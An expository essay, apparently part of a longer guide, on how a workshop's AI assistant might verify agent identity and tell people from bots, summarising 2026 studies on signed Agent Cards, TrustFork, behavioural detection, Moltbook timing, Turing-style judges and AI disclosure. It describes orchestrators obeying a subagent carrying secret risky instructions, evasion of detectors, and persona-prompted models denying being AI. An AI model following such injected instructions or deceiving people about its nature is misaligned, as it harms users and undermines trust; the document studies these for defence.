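A signed card is about as good as a signed request as evidence of identity. If the workshop's assistant can tie the key to a domain, it knows that whoever controls the key approved the card's description, but the listed skills are still claims. A transport company's agent could validly sign a card that says it delivers wardrobes to the third floor even if it had never delivered one. The assistant also needs a live check, such as a signed nonce, because anyone can copy a card.

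A system that trusts Agent Cards without verifying them is easy to mislead. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which forged cards changed which agent a system chose for a job. Signatures would make such forgery harder. The paper's own experiment measured how strongly displayed names, true and false, affect an agent's decisions, and tested whether proof that the names are genuine makes those decisions safer.

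### How names affected decisions in TrustFork

The experiment uses a benchmark called TrustFork. In each of its 1,890 tasks, a main agent, the orchestrator, must complete a job by delegating parts of it to four subagents. The orchestrator can't work on the files itself, so it has to decide whom to ask, whom to trust with checking, and who may make changes. One subagent has secret instructions to pursue a risky goal, such as carrying out an attack hidden in a web page, while the other three serve the user.

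The orchestrator chooses from a list that may show each subagent's model name, whether it is a top-tier or a cheaper model, and whether it comes from the orchestrator's own model family. Some tasks show accurate labels, some swap or reverse them, and some hide them. In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and the machine had a program that was advertised as a cleanup tool but would delete every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to an outside subagent that the list falsely labeled as part of the orchestrator's family. The subagent ran the program, and another subagent checked it only after the files were gone.

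Mao and colleagues tested eight models as orchestrators in three harnesses, for 16 combinations and 27,826 valid runs. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on the final action, which the risky answer determined in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. The labels may not explain all of these differences, because the set of models behind them also changed in the paper's paired examples.

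The paper's headline figure of 72.0% covers only runs in which another subagent's answer contradicted the risky one. It measures how often the orchestrator still followed the risky advice or let it govern the work, averaged with equal weight over the 16 combinations. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 48.0% to 100%.

The 72.0% is not the share of all tasks that went wrong. When the orchestrator could consult as few subagents as it liked, no answer was contradicted in 73.2% of tasks. Mao and colleagues list only 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, which suggests that the 72.0% is based on a small part of the data. The figure also doesn't measure damage, since Kimi-K2.6, the orchestrator with the 100% rate, had one of the lowest scores for harm. A language model judged the runs, and it agreed with human experts on this event in 92.7% of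 the 96 runs they checked.

### Hiding, attesting and verifying

Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. *Hiding* removes the identity labels. *Attesting* keeps the labels and adds proof that they are genuine. *Verifying* requires a check of the proposed action before anyone changes a file. They scored each run from 0 to 100 on eight measures of failure, including harm at the end of the task, with higher scores being worse. Eight measures across three harnesses gave 24 comparisons with the default.

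| Remedy | Final harm, OpenCode | Final harm, OpenClaw | Final harm, Pi | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | |
| Hiding | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 20 of 24 |
| Attesting | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 11 of 24 |
| Verifying | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 14 of 24 |

Hiding the labels helped most consistently, but mainly by making the orchestrator notice risks and change its decision more often. It reduced final harm only under OpenClaw, and harm rose slightly in the other harnesses. Verification worked well in the two harnesses that usually passed the subagents' answers back to the orchestrator. It was limited under OpenClaw because a safer answer reached the orchestrator in only 20% of tasks. Under OpenCode, the average task time rose from 153 seconds to 270 with hidden labels and 341 with verification.

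Attesting raised final harm in all three harnesses, though the 0.2-point rise under OpenClaw is too small to mean much. Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to attestation preserving the identity cue and making it more credible. The danger in these tasks came from a subagent's secret instructions, and proof of which model it runs on doesn't reveal those. Attestation instead gave an orchestrator that already favoured certain names a reason to favour them more. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only the scores, and it used a single orchestrator, which is weak evidence for a general effect.

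### From subagents to outside parties

A proven name should be less dangerous for the workshop's assistant than for a TrustFork orchestrator. An orchestrator gives the subagent it picks permission to change files, while a customer's booking agent gets no such permission, whatever its name. TrustFork's labels describe models and don't identify who will answer for a mistake. A signature from agent.example ties the request to an address with a history, so the workshop can block the address or complain to its operator. In TrustFork one subagent in four is always compromised, and nothing suggests that the rate is that high among the workshop's visitors.

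The conditions that produced the harm can still arise with outsiders. A signed request from a well-known company's agent may contain instructions picked up from a malicious page. The assistant would then see a genuine name beside dangerous text, as the orchestrator did. If a language model gives extra weight to names it recognises, the word "verified" could make it less careful with these requests. Nobody has run the TrustFork comparison with outside parties, so the size of this effect is unknown.

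The workshop can get most of the benefit of signatures without taking that risk. Ordinary code in the harness can check the signature, look up the operator's history, and set limits, such as three open bookings per operator until customers have kept a few of them. The code can then pass the request's text to the model with the same warning it attaches to any outsider's text, and leave out the famous name unless the task needs it. This also fits Cloudflare's point that sites want some bots and don't want some humans, because the limits depend on what the operator's agents have done at the workshop rather than on how well known the operator is.

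## Telling people from software by timing and movement

Most programs that visit the workshop's website don't sign anything, and neither do people, but the site can still record how a visitor uses it. The page runs a script in the visitor's browser that records the time of each key press, click and scroll. The script sends this record to the harness, which compares it with what people and programs usually produce.

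An agent has evidence from timing or movement only when its principal runs the page or app where the counterparty types and clicks, or when the harness can see when an account posts. Emails and chat messages normally arrive complete, so they don't show how they were typed. A program that submits a form without opening the page also leaves no record of input, though a form submitted without any typing is suspicious.

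These records help show whether a person or software is operating the page. When the workshop's regular customer lets an agent control her browser, the movements may be the only sign of it.

### What a page can record

- *Typing.* The browser reports when each key goes down and comes up. The page can work out how long the visitor holds each key and how much time passes before the next one. It can also detect pasted text, and text that appears in a field without any key press.
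- *Mouse path.* A hand moving a mouse produces a stream of position reports, from which the page can measure speed, direction and curvature. Software can jump straight to a button, which produces a single position report followed at once by a click.
- *Scrolling.* The page can measure how far each burst of scrolling goes and how long it lasts.
- *Gaps between actions.* A visitor may pause to read before clicking, or complete a whole form in two seconds.

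Pages can also read a browser fingerprint, a set of technical details such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. A fingerprint describes the computer and browser rather than the behaviour of whoever is using them.

### Seven browsing agents and 56 students

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared both kinds of evidence on a website they built for the study. Seven browsing agents (AI agents that operate a web browser) each completed 1,000 sessions of booking a flight, shopping for keyboards or replying to a forum thread. Fifty-six undergraduates, using their own computers, contributed 546 sessions.

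Typing separated the two groups clearly. The table gives averages in milliseconds.

| Who typed | Gap between keys | Time each key was held |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 120.4 | 97.5 |
| Skyvern | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome, when told to type | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The students' timing also varied far more, and they often pressed one key before releasing the last. The other three agents, ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet, pasted their text. Claude normally filled a field in one step, but it was the only agent that switched to typing when the forum task told it to. An agent's traces can therefore depend on its user's wording. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), another study of web agents, gives the influence of prompts as one reason agents are hard to tell apart.

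No agent in the FP-Agent experiment moved the pointer continuously between clicks. Most agents also scrolled less far and for less time than the students, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer. Corrections were less helpful for telling students from agents, because students pressed delete about as often as Manus and Skyvern did. Manus cleared fields before typing, and Skyvern repeatedly typed an answer, deleted it and typed another version.

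Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers to sort sessions into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. They used 80% of the sessions for training and the rest for testing. Two rates describe performance on a class. Precision is the share of sessions given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of sessions in the class that receive the right label. The F₁ score combines them:

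F₁ = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*).

| Evidence used | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.822 |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The fingerprint errors came from Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but only because the students used different computers. If a customer runs Claude in her own browser, the fingerprint would probably be much the same whether she or Claude was clicking.

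With both kinds of evidence, the classifier mistook no student for an agent and no agent for a student. But the test data included only about 109 student sessions, and these were not independent because each student contributed several. Even with 109 independent sessions, a classifier that mistook students for agents nearly 3% of the time could have made no errors. The students may also type and scroll differently from older customers or people with tremors.

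### New tasks, new agents and Cloudflare

The scores fell when Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third:

| Task kept out of training | F₁ from behaviour | F₁ from both |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Wang and colleagues take the right-hand column as a sign that fingerprints make detection more robust. But the agents that ran locally all used the same few test machines, and their fingerprints mostly reflected those machines, so the classifier may partly have been recognising the laboratory's computers. The workshop's visitors will use other machines, so the behaviour column is probably a better guide to performance on a new website. That column covers all eight classes together, though, so many of the errors could be one agent mistaken for another.

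The classifier also has no label for an agent it has never seen, so it must assign that agent to one of the eight classes. It also needs time, and a customer asking the price of a table may leave before it has enough. Scores based on behaviour kept rising for about three minutes, and scores based on both kinds of evidence kept rising for about one minute.

Wang and colleagues also put their site behind Cloudflare's free bot controls and switched on the two settings aimed at AI. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identifies itself. FP-Agent recognised all seven, but it had trained on sessions from those same agents, while Cloudflare's free controls mainly target known crawlers and assistants. On this evidence, a small business shouldn't rely on the free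 settings to catch agents that don't declare themselves, though the result may not apply to Cloudflare's paid products.

### Detectors that know only people and bots

Many detectors have just two labels, human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) examined how such detectors classify an AI agent. They trained four types of model on recordings of people and simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser.

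| Type of model | Agent sessions labelled human |
|---|---|
| MLP, a simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network for tables of data | 34.5% |
| Random forest, a set of decision trees | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, decision trees built in sequence | 0% |

Choudhary and colleagues then added a third label, "agent", and trained new detectors on examples of all three classes. In 30 runs, covering three types of model and ten random splits of the data, these detectors made no errors on agents.

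Choudhary and colleagues blame the original gap on the two labels. The training data explains at least as much, because the first detectors were trained without any examples of agents and the new ones were trained with them. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a two-label detector trained with agents marked as bots would label them as bots. A third label helps the workshop in a different way, by letting it block scripts that fill its form with advertising and still take bookings from customers' agents.

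### The signal comes from the automation tool

Choudhary and colleagues expected an agent's reasoning to show in its timing. A language model pauses to process a page and then carries out several actions quickly, so the gaps between its actions should be either long or short. They built four features to capture this pattern, but their detector still caught every agent when they removed all four.

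Two simpler features were enough: how often the page receives mouse-movement reports and how much click length varies. Both reflect Playwright, the program that carried out Claude's instructions in the browser. A person using a physical mouse produces a stream of small movements and holds the button for a slightly different time at each click, whereas Playwright sends few or no movements and its clicks are nearly uniform in length. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that their detector recognises the automation tool, not the agent's thinking. It could therefore also flag a person whose accessibility software clicks for her, and it might miss an agent that uses a different tool.

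XGBoost detected every agent even without a third label, but Choudhary and colleagues call that success brittle because it depended on the absence of scroll and mouse events. Their own detector depends on much the same absences, so the criticism applies to it too.

One of their results shows why a detection rate means little without the matching error rate. A detector that used only the straightness of the mouse path caught 100% of agents because it labelled every visitor an agent. The three classes were equally large, so two-thirds of those labels were wrong.

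When given all the features, the three-label detectors mislabelled between 0.7% and 1.5% of the human sessions, always as bots. Those rates depend on the simulated bots, whose features the researchers drew from assumed distributions. Real bots could be easier or harder to separate from people. The agent results don't have that weakness, but they come from one model controlling one browser with one tool.

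Another concern is that the human recordings came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agent filled in forms, scrolled and logged in. Detection of agents stayed perfect after the researchers removed every typing and scrolling feature, which partly addresses this. But someone else had recorded the people, and a difference in recording methods could also affect how many mouse movements appear in the data.

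### Posting times on Moltbook

An agent that can't see a counterparty's typing may still see when it posts. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, became a test of how much posting times reveal. Most of its members ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a schedule, called a heartbeat, to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent's owner can also tell it to post at any moment, and a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent.

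Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at regular intervals and one prompted by a person would not. He measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

CoV = σ / μ.

Suppose three accounts each make five posts, with an average gap of four hours:

| Account | Gaps between posts | σ | CoV |
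|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours | 0.71 hours | 0.18 |
| B | 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours | 4.64 hours | 1.16 |
| C | 2 seconds, 2 seconds, 2 seconds and 16 hours | 6.93 hours | 1.73 |

Li counted an account as autonomous if its CoV was below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it was above 1.0. By these thresholds, account A would count as autonomous and B and C as human-influenced, although a person could hardly have typed C's first four posts within six seconds.

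Li's data covered 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but only 9,838 had posted the five times he required. He classified 15.3% of those as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. He had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-influenced to check the labels against. Neither the accounts' content nor their ownership was significantly associated with regularity, so they didn't support the labels either.

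An agent can follow its heartbeat exactly and still post irregularly. Suppose that at each check it posts with probability *p*, independently of what it did before. The number of checks from one post to the next then has mean 1/*p* and standard deviation √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so

CoV = √(1 − *p*).

An agent that posts on half of its checks has a CoV of about 0.71, which Li would class as mixed. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous. The checking schedule could also change. Li describes a minimum of four hours between checks, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction to check every 30 minutes and counts six changes to the site's instructions within 40 days.

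### The shutdown test

Li's main evidence for his labels comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline on 31 January. When the site returned on 3 February, every agent's login had been reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people returned first and that his measure identified them.

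The outage could have produced much of that result by itself. Li removed gaps shorter than a second but describes no correction for the outage, which he says lasted 44 hours. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the rest of the fourteen days would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44, giving a CoV of 1.02. The dates and times he states imply an outage of about 68 hours, which would raise the CoV to about 1.56. Either way, his method would classify this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. Accounts that returned at once had often been active before the breach, so their records included the long gap. The overall figure also covers many accounts that joined later and had no such gap.

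Li's account has other problems. He also reports that 47.9% of accounts were autonomous from 3 to 6 February and attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before people did, which is the opposite of his main conclusion. His data include comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so an early return shows that the owner was attentive, but not who decided what the agent wrote.

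### Irregular timing from automated accounts

Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in the opposite way. They calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active agents still posting at the end of a 40-day period, and 99 were irregular at a threshold of 0.7. Their actions came in rapid bursts separated by long silences, and 26% of all gaps between actions were shorter than a second. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that these accounts were automated.

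Zerhoudi and colleagues' result shows that irregular timing is no evidence of a person, because software working in bursts produces it too. It doesn't prove that Li's irregular accounts were also automated, because the two studies measured slightly different things. Li used only posts and left out gaps under a second, while Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and chose the most active accounts, which are the most likely to be scripts.

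The length of the gaps between messages is better evidence than their regularity. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, describes a Moltbook agent that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody could have typed the comment in that interval, but the agent's owner could have told it what to write a few minutes earlier, so the timing doesn't rule out a human puppeteer, although Lewis says it does.

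For an account that the workshop's harness observes over several weeks, posting times support these conclusions:

| Pattern | What the harness can conclude |
|---|---|
| Long messages with almost no time between them | Software sent them, perhaps on a person's orders |
| Even gaps, day and night | The account follows a schedule; a person may have written the messages in advance |
| Uneven gaps | Nothing without other evidence |

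The harness should use the time the counterparty sent each message, if a reliable record exists. A mail server that holds several emails and delivers them together can make a person look like a script.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to let people in and keep software out. In early versions, visitors had to read distorted letters, and later ones used pictures and puzzles. Software can now solve many of these, and some bot operators pay workers to solve the rest. Newer systems often show no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA, for example, scores cursor movements, cookies and the device's history, so it uses some of the same evidence as FP-Agent.

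For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six web agents to protected test sites between January and May 2026. The protections included two CAPTCHA systems, Cloudflare's Turnstile, and Anubis, which makes the visitor's computer solve a calculation. Some of the agents got past all the protections. A calculation can't tell people from software, because a computer does the work in either case. It only makes mass visits more expensive.

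A solved CAPTCHA is therefore weak evidence that the visitor is a person. But it may stop simple scripts, which is reason enough to keep one on the workshop's form. Fayolle and colleagues could still distinguish all six agents from people by combining details of the network connection, the request headers and the browser.

All these results are for agents as their makers supply them. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that deliberately imitating a person can defeat current detectors. A verdict of "person" is therefore weaker evidence than a verdict of "software", and the workshop shouldn't make a payment or a large discount depend on a "person" verdict.

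### Tests for being an AI

Moltbook had the reverse problem of keeping people out. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, an agent registered by sending the site a single request, and a person then vouched for it by email and with a post on X. These steps established that the agent had an owner but didn't test whether an AI would write the posts.

A site could instead set a task that an AI can easily finish in the time allowed but a person can't, such as summarising a long passage within two seconds. AgentDID's timed task works this way, though it is meant to check an agent's condition. A correct answer shows only that the party has access to a capable AI, since a person can use a short script to forward the task to a chatbot and then write everything else herself.

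Repeating the task throughout a conversation would make that less convenient, but each answer would still be evidence only about the moment it arrived. Timing has the same limit. The 601-character comment shows that software sent that comment, but a person could type the next one from the same account.

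## Telling people from software by what they say

When the workshop's assistant has no record of how the sender typed a message, it can still check the wording for signs that an AI wrote it, or ask the sender.

A message's wording is evidence about who wrote it, but the writer isn't always the sender. A timber merchant may let a chatbot draft his emails and read each one before he sends it. A script can also send five hundred workshops a message that a person wrote once. In both cases, a detector could be right about the writer and still mislead an agent about its counterparty. Experiments usually avoid this complication by making each speaker either a person or a program.

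### Picking the human from two conversations

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well software can judge a Turing test. It uses 557 pairs of conversations selected from an earlier study by Jones and Bergen. In each round of that study, a human interrogator spent five minutes chatting with two witnesses, one human and one AI, and then said which was human. A judge in the benchmark reads both conversations and picks the one with the human witness, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. The table shows some of the judges, each at its best setting.

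| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.20% |
| The human interrogators | 54.58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.04% |
| DetectGPT | 46.32% |

Hager and colleagues class GPTZero, a commercial detector, with methods that calculate how likely a language model would be to produce each word, given the words before it. A text made up of very likely words probably came from a model. DetectGPT also relies on such probabilities, but it did no better than guessing when Hager and colleagues ran it with a small language model.

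The language models received only a plain request to choose. Newer and larger ones usually did better, but extra reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 63.20% without reasoning and 58.35% with the maximum. An agent that runs on a small model shouldn't rely on its own impression, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than chance. The human interrogators did only slightly better than chance, but they had to decide within five minutes, while the software read finished transcripts.

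### Why a single conversation is harder to judge

When GPTZero had to label conversations one at a time, its accuracy was 77.38%. Choosing between two witnesses is easier because the judge knows that exactly one is human and only has to rank them. Suppose GPTZero gives the person a 90% probability of being human and the AI 70%. It would choose correctly between the two, but it would label the AI human if it saw that conversation alone.

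A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Assume that the scores of people and of AIs follow two bell curves of equal width, with their averages *d* standard deviations apart. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its average. Then

accuracy on one conversation = Φ(*d*/2), with the best possible cut-off, and

accuracy on a pair = Φ(*d*/√2).

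An accuracy of 77.38% on single conversations gives *d* ≈ 1.50, which implies about 86% on pairs. Comparing two conversations instead of judging one could therefore account for most of the rise to 89.41%. The rest may be because both witnesses in a pair talked to the same interrogator and often answered the same questions.

The workshop sees each stranger's enquiry on its own, so 77% is the more relevant figure. It may still be too high for ordinary messages, because the interrogators were trying to expose the AI, so their questions probably drew out more evidence than a question about a table would. Hager and colleagues also don't report how GPTZero's errors divide between people labelled as AI and AIs labelled as people. The workshop would need to know both error rates, and what share of its visitors are bots, before turning anyone away.

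### A student persona and a chatbot from the 1960s

In 271 of the pairs, the AI had a persona prompt with instructions to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old, keep most replies under five words, leave out full stops and apostrophes, and use a little slang.

| Judge | AI without a persona | AI with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.80% | 59.04% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.36% | 57.56% |
| The human interrogators | 68.53% | 39.85% |

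The interrogators took the AI for the human in about 60% of the persona pairs. Opus's overall score of 77.92% therefore depends on the mix of pairs in the benchmark, and would be about 59% if every bot had persona instructions. Anyone who runs a bot can write such instructions in a few minutes.

GPTZero did about as well with the persona as without it, but failed on Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that matches patterns in a message and turns the user's own words into a reply. It was right on 36 of the 61 Eliza pairs (59%), which is too close to half to rule out guessing. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 got all 61 right. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general. On the workshop's web form, a script that sends a message written by a person will probably pass as human with a detector of this type, but a language model may detect that the message doesn't respond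 to anything the assistant said.

Using both kinds of detector might cover both weaknesses. Hager and colleagues suggest testing the combination but haven't measured it.

All the AI witnesses were older systems: Eliza, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Llama 405B. The best judges came out later and may have seen these systems' output in training. Hager and colleagues run a live leaderboard for newer judges, but it still tests them against the same witnesses, so a high score wouldn't show whether a judge can recognise a recently released model.

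### Judging speech

If the assistant also answers the workshop's phone, it can listen for signs of an artificial voice. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI models and 397 people to judge whether one of the speakers in a recorded dialogue was human. The test set had 430 dialogues of three types: two people talking, a person talking to an AI voice system, and text-to-speech programs reading a script for two speakers.

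| Judge | Two people | AI voice system | Text-to-speech | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.3% | 83.6% | 63.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.8% | 72.9% | 57.6% | 62.8% |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11.3% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio-Preview | 96.5% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 41.2% |
| Model trained for the task | 95.1% | 97.2% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

Li and colleagues found that the nine general models averaged 0.4527 accuracy, compared with 0.7284 for people. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview labelled almost everything human, while SeaLLMs-Audio labelled most speakers machines. If the workshop replaced the first model with the second, its assistant could go from accepting nearly every artificial caller to rejecting most human callers.

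About two-thirds of the test dialogues were artificial, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, more than any of the nine general models. When the human and artificial dialogues are weighted equally, the nine models average about 50%, the same as guessing, while people still score about 72%.

The last row shows a model that Li and colleagues trained. It rates each dialogue on 18 features, such as pauses, filler words, emotional tone and excessive agreement, and a simple classifier uses the ratings to label the dialogue human or artificial. It misclassified only 4% of the test dialogues. Part of its success could come from differences in recording, because volunteers recorded the AI conversations in a studio, while many of the human ones came from existing collections. That explanation is less likely because the model also correctly classified 97.4% of 192 dialogues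 from three other sources, including noisy telephone calls. But only 64 of those dialogues were artificial, all from one text-to-speech program.

The workshop would therefore do better to use a detector built for speech than to ask a general model whether a voice is human. The voice systems in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and people took them for human in only 7% to 31% of trials. Newer systems may be harder to detect.

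### Recognising which model is speaking

An agent that already knows it is dealing with an AI might try to recognise the model. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to measure this in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*. They showed a language model a single answer, such as a maths solution or a news summary, and asked it which model family had produced the answer: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama or Mistral.

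Models recognised their own family best, and many did so more than 90% of the time. But this measure leaves out false alarms, so a model that named its own family every time would score 100%. The F₁ score also counts false alarms, and on maths solutions the GPT models reached only 0.37 for their own family.

The models were much better at recognising systems released before their own training data ended (33.8% correct) than newer ones (14.9%). If the list contained only the five families, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the models had no useful ability to recognise new systems.

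*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on a different task. Each model talked to a partner that was either another copy of itself or a different model instructed to imitate it, and had to identify which. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 68%. The other six scored between 45% and 58%.

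Strong judges needed more than one reply. In a smaller test, Opus judged conversations in which Gemini imitated it, and was right 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found a similar effect with a simple classifier, which identified the model behind an answer with 59% accuracy from the second turn and 85% from the fourth. Longer conversations didn't consistently help the judges in Inverse Turing Bench, perhaps because an AI with a persona can stay in character for several minutes.

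Even a correct answer would be of limited use to the workshop, because thousands of customers' agents may run on Claude and the model's name doesn't show whom an agent acts for. The name may be more useful to an attacker. Choi and colleagues found that another model's identity could help models get past its safeguards, which gives the workshop's assistant a reason not to volunteer which model it runs on.

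### Asking the counterparty

The assistant can ask a visitor, "Are you a person or an AI?" *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems answer this question truthfully. It tested six text systems, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, with 20 versions of the question under 35 different sets of instructions. Each combination was repeated ten times, giving 7,000 answers per system. An answer counted as disclosure only if the system clearly said it was an AI, so evasions counted as failures.

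| Instructions to the AI | How often it disclosed that it was an AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always, except for Hume's EVI |
| Play a named person, such as 20-year-old Jane | Under 50% for most systems |
| Play that person and never break character | Less often still |
| Play that person and never say you are an AI | Under 1.5% for all six |

Instructions to play a character suppressed many truthful answers, even though they didn't mention hiding. A company that gives its sales agent a human name and biography may therefore end up with an agent that denies being an AI. Gausen and colleagues tried adding an instruction to always disclose when asked, but the two systems they tested still disclosed less than 25% of the time when they were also told to hide.

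These results come from single questions in English, and the systems are no longer current. Newer models may be more truthful, but the instructions would probably still matter.

Models admit to being AIs less often when asked indirectly. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen open-weight models how they had acquired their knowledge and three related questions, without asking whether they were AIs. With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being AIs in 99.8% to 99.9% of answers. When they played professionals, the figure fell to 36.2%, ranging from 24.0% for a neurosurgeon to 60.1% for a financial adviser. Some answers described medical school and surgical training.

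In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon role, Diep added one sentence telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature, and disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%. An operator who wants an agent with a persona to be honest about being an AI should therefore say so specifically, and then test the agent, because the model still didn't disclose in a third of its answers.

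A "no" to "Are you an AI?" is useful evidence only if people give it more often than AIs do. Suppose 99% of people say no. An AI with ordinary assistant instructions might say no 1% of the time, so the answer would be 99 times as likely from a person. An AI with orders to hide fails to disclose at least 98.5% of the time. If all those failures are denials, a "no" is about equally likely from a person and from that AI. The question therefore helps distinguish people from bots that aren't hiding, including most customers' booking agents, but not from bots whose operators want them to pass as people.

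A "yes" to the question "Are you software?" is stronger evidence than a "no", since a person writing to a furniture workshop has little reason to pretend to be software. But someone may be joking or want access to a service reserved for AI agents, such as Moltbook. A "yes" also doesn't establish whom the agent acts for or what it is authorized to do, so the assistant should treat the agent as an unknown bot until it presents a credential or a signed request.

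Asking visitors whether they are human takes almost no effort, and the assistant can reasonably do it before a conversation in which the answer matters, such as one about a discount for human customers. But it should require a personhood credential before giving the discount, rather than rely on the visitor's answer.

### Disclosure duties in the European Union

Some AI systems have to identify themselves without being asked. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, by the first interaction at the latest. A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, explain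 the duty and its exceptions, such as when the artificial origin is obvious and for some systems used by law enforcement. According to the law firm CMS, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law protects natural persons, meaning human beings, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists direct communication with one among the conditions for the duty to disclose. A customer's booking agent therefore doesn't have to tell the workshop's assistant that it is an AI when the two programs deal only with each other. But the workshop's assistant answers people through the web form, so its provider has to make sure they know it is an AI.

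An agent often can't tell whether a person or a program will read its message. Conventus Law reports that the Commission, in its May 2026 draft guidelines, asked such an agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person was reasonably foreseeable. An agent that follows this rule would identify itself in an email to a small workshop, because the owner may well read it. The assistant can check the first message for such a notice before asking any questions.

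The assistant can't infer much from the absence of a notice. A fraudster won't obey the rule, and a simple script may fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system. The duty covers providers outside the EU only if they offer the system there or people in the EU use its output. A notice is as informative as a truthful "yes", but its absence is slightly less informative than a "no", since a person wouldn't add a notice either.

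Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, this duty has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems that were on the market before August. A reliable mark would be better evidence of an AI author than the style of a text. But it would not identify the sender, so a mark in the timber merchant's email might mean only that he had help writing it. Unmarked text may still involve AI, because the law exempts AI that gives only standard editing help and some providers may ignore the law.

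### Recognising a particular person by style or voice

The workshop's owner writes short emails, never uses exclamation marks and signs off with her initials. An assistant that has read hundreds of her emails could compare a new message with her usual style. Software can also compare voices, by turning a recording of the caller and an earlier recording of the owner into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. Both methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. Raising that minimum reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

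The owner may fail a style check if she writes differently on her phone than at her desk, or if she lets an AI polish her longer emails. Many messages, such as "Please pay this today", are also too short to show who wrote them.

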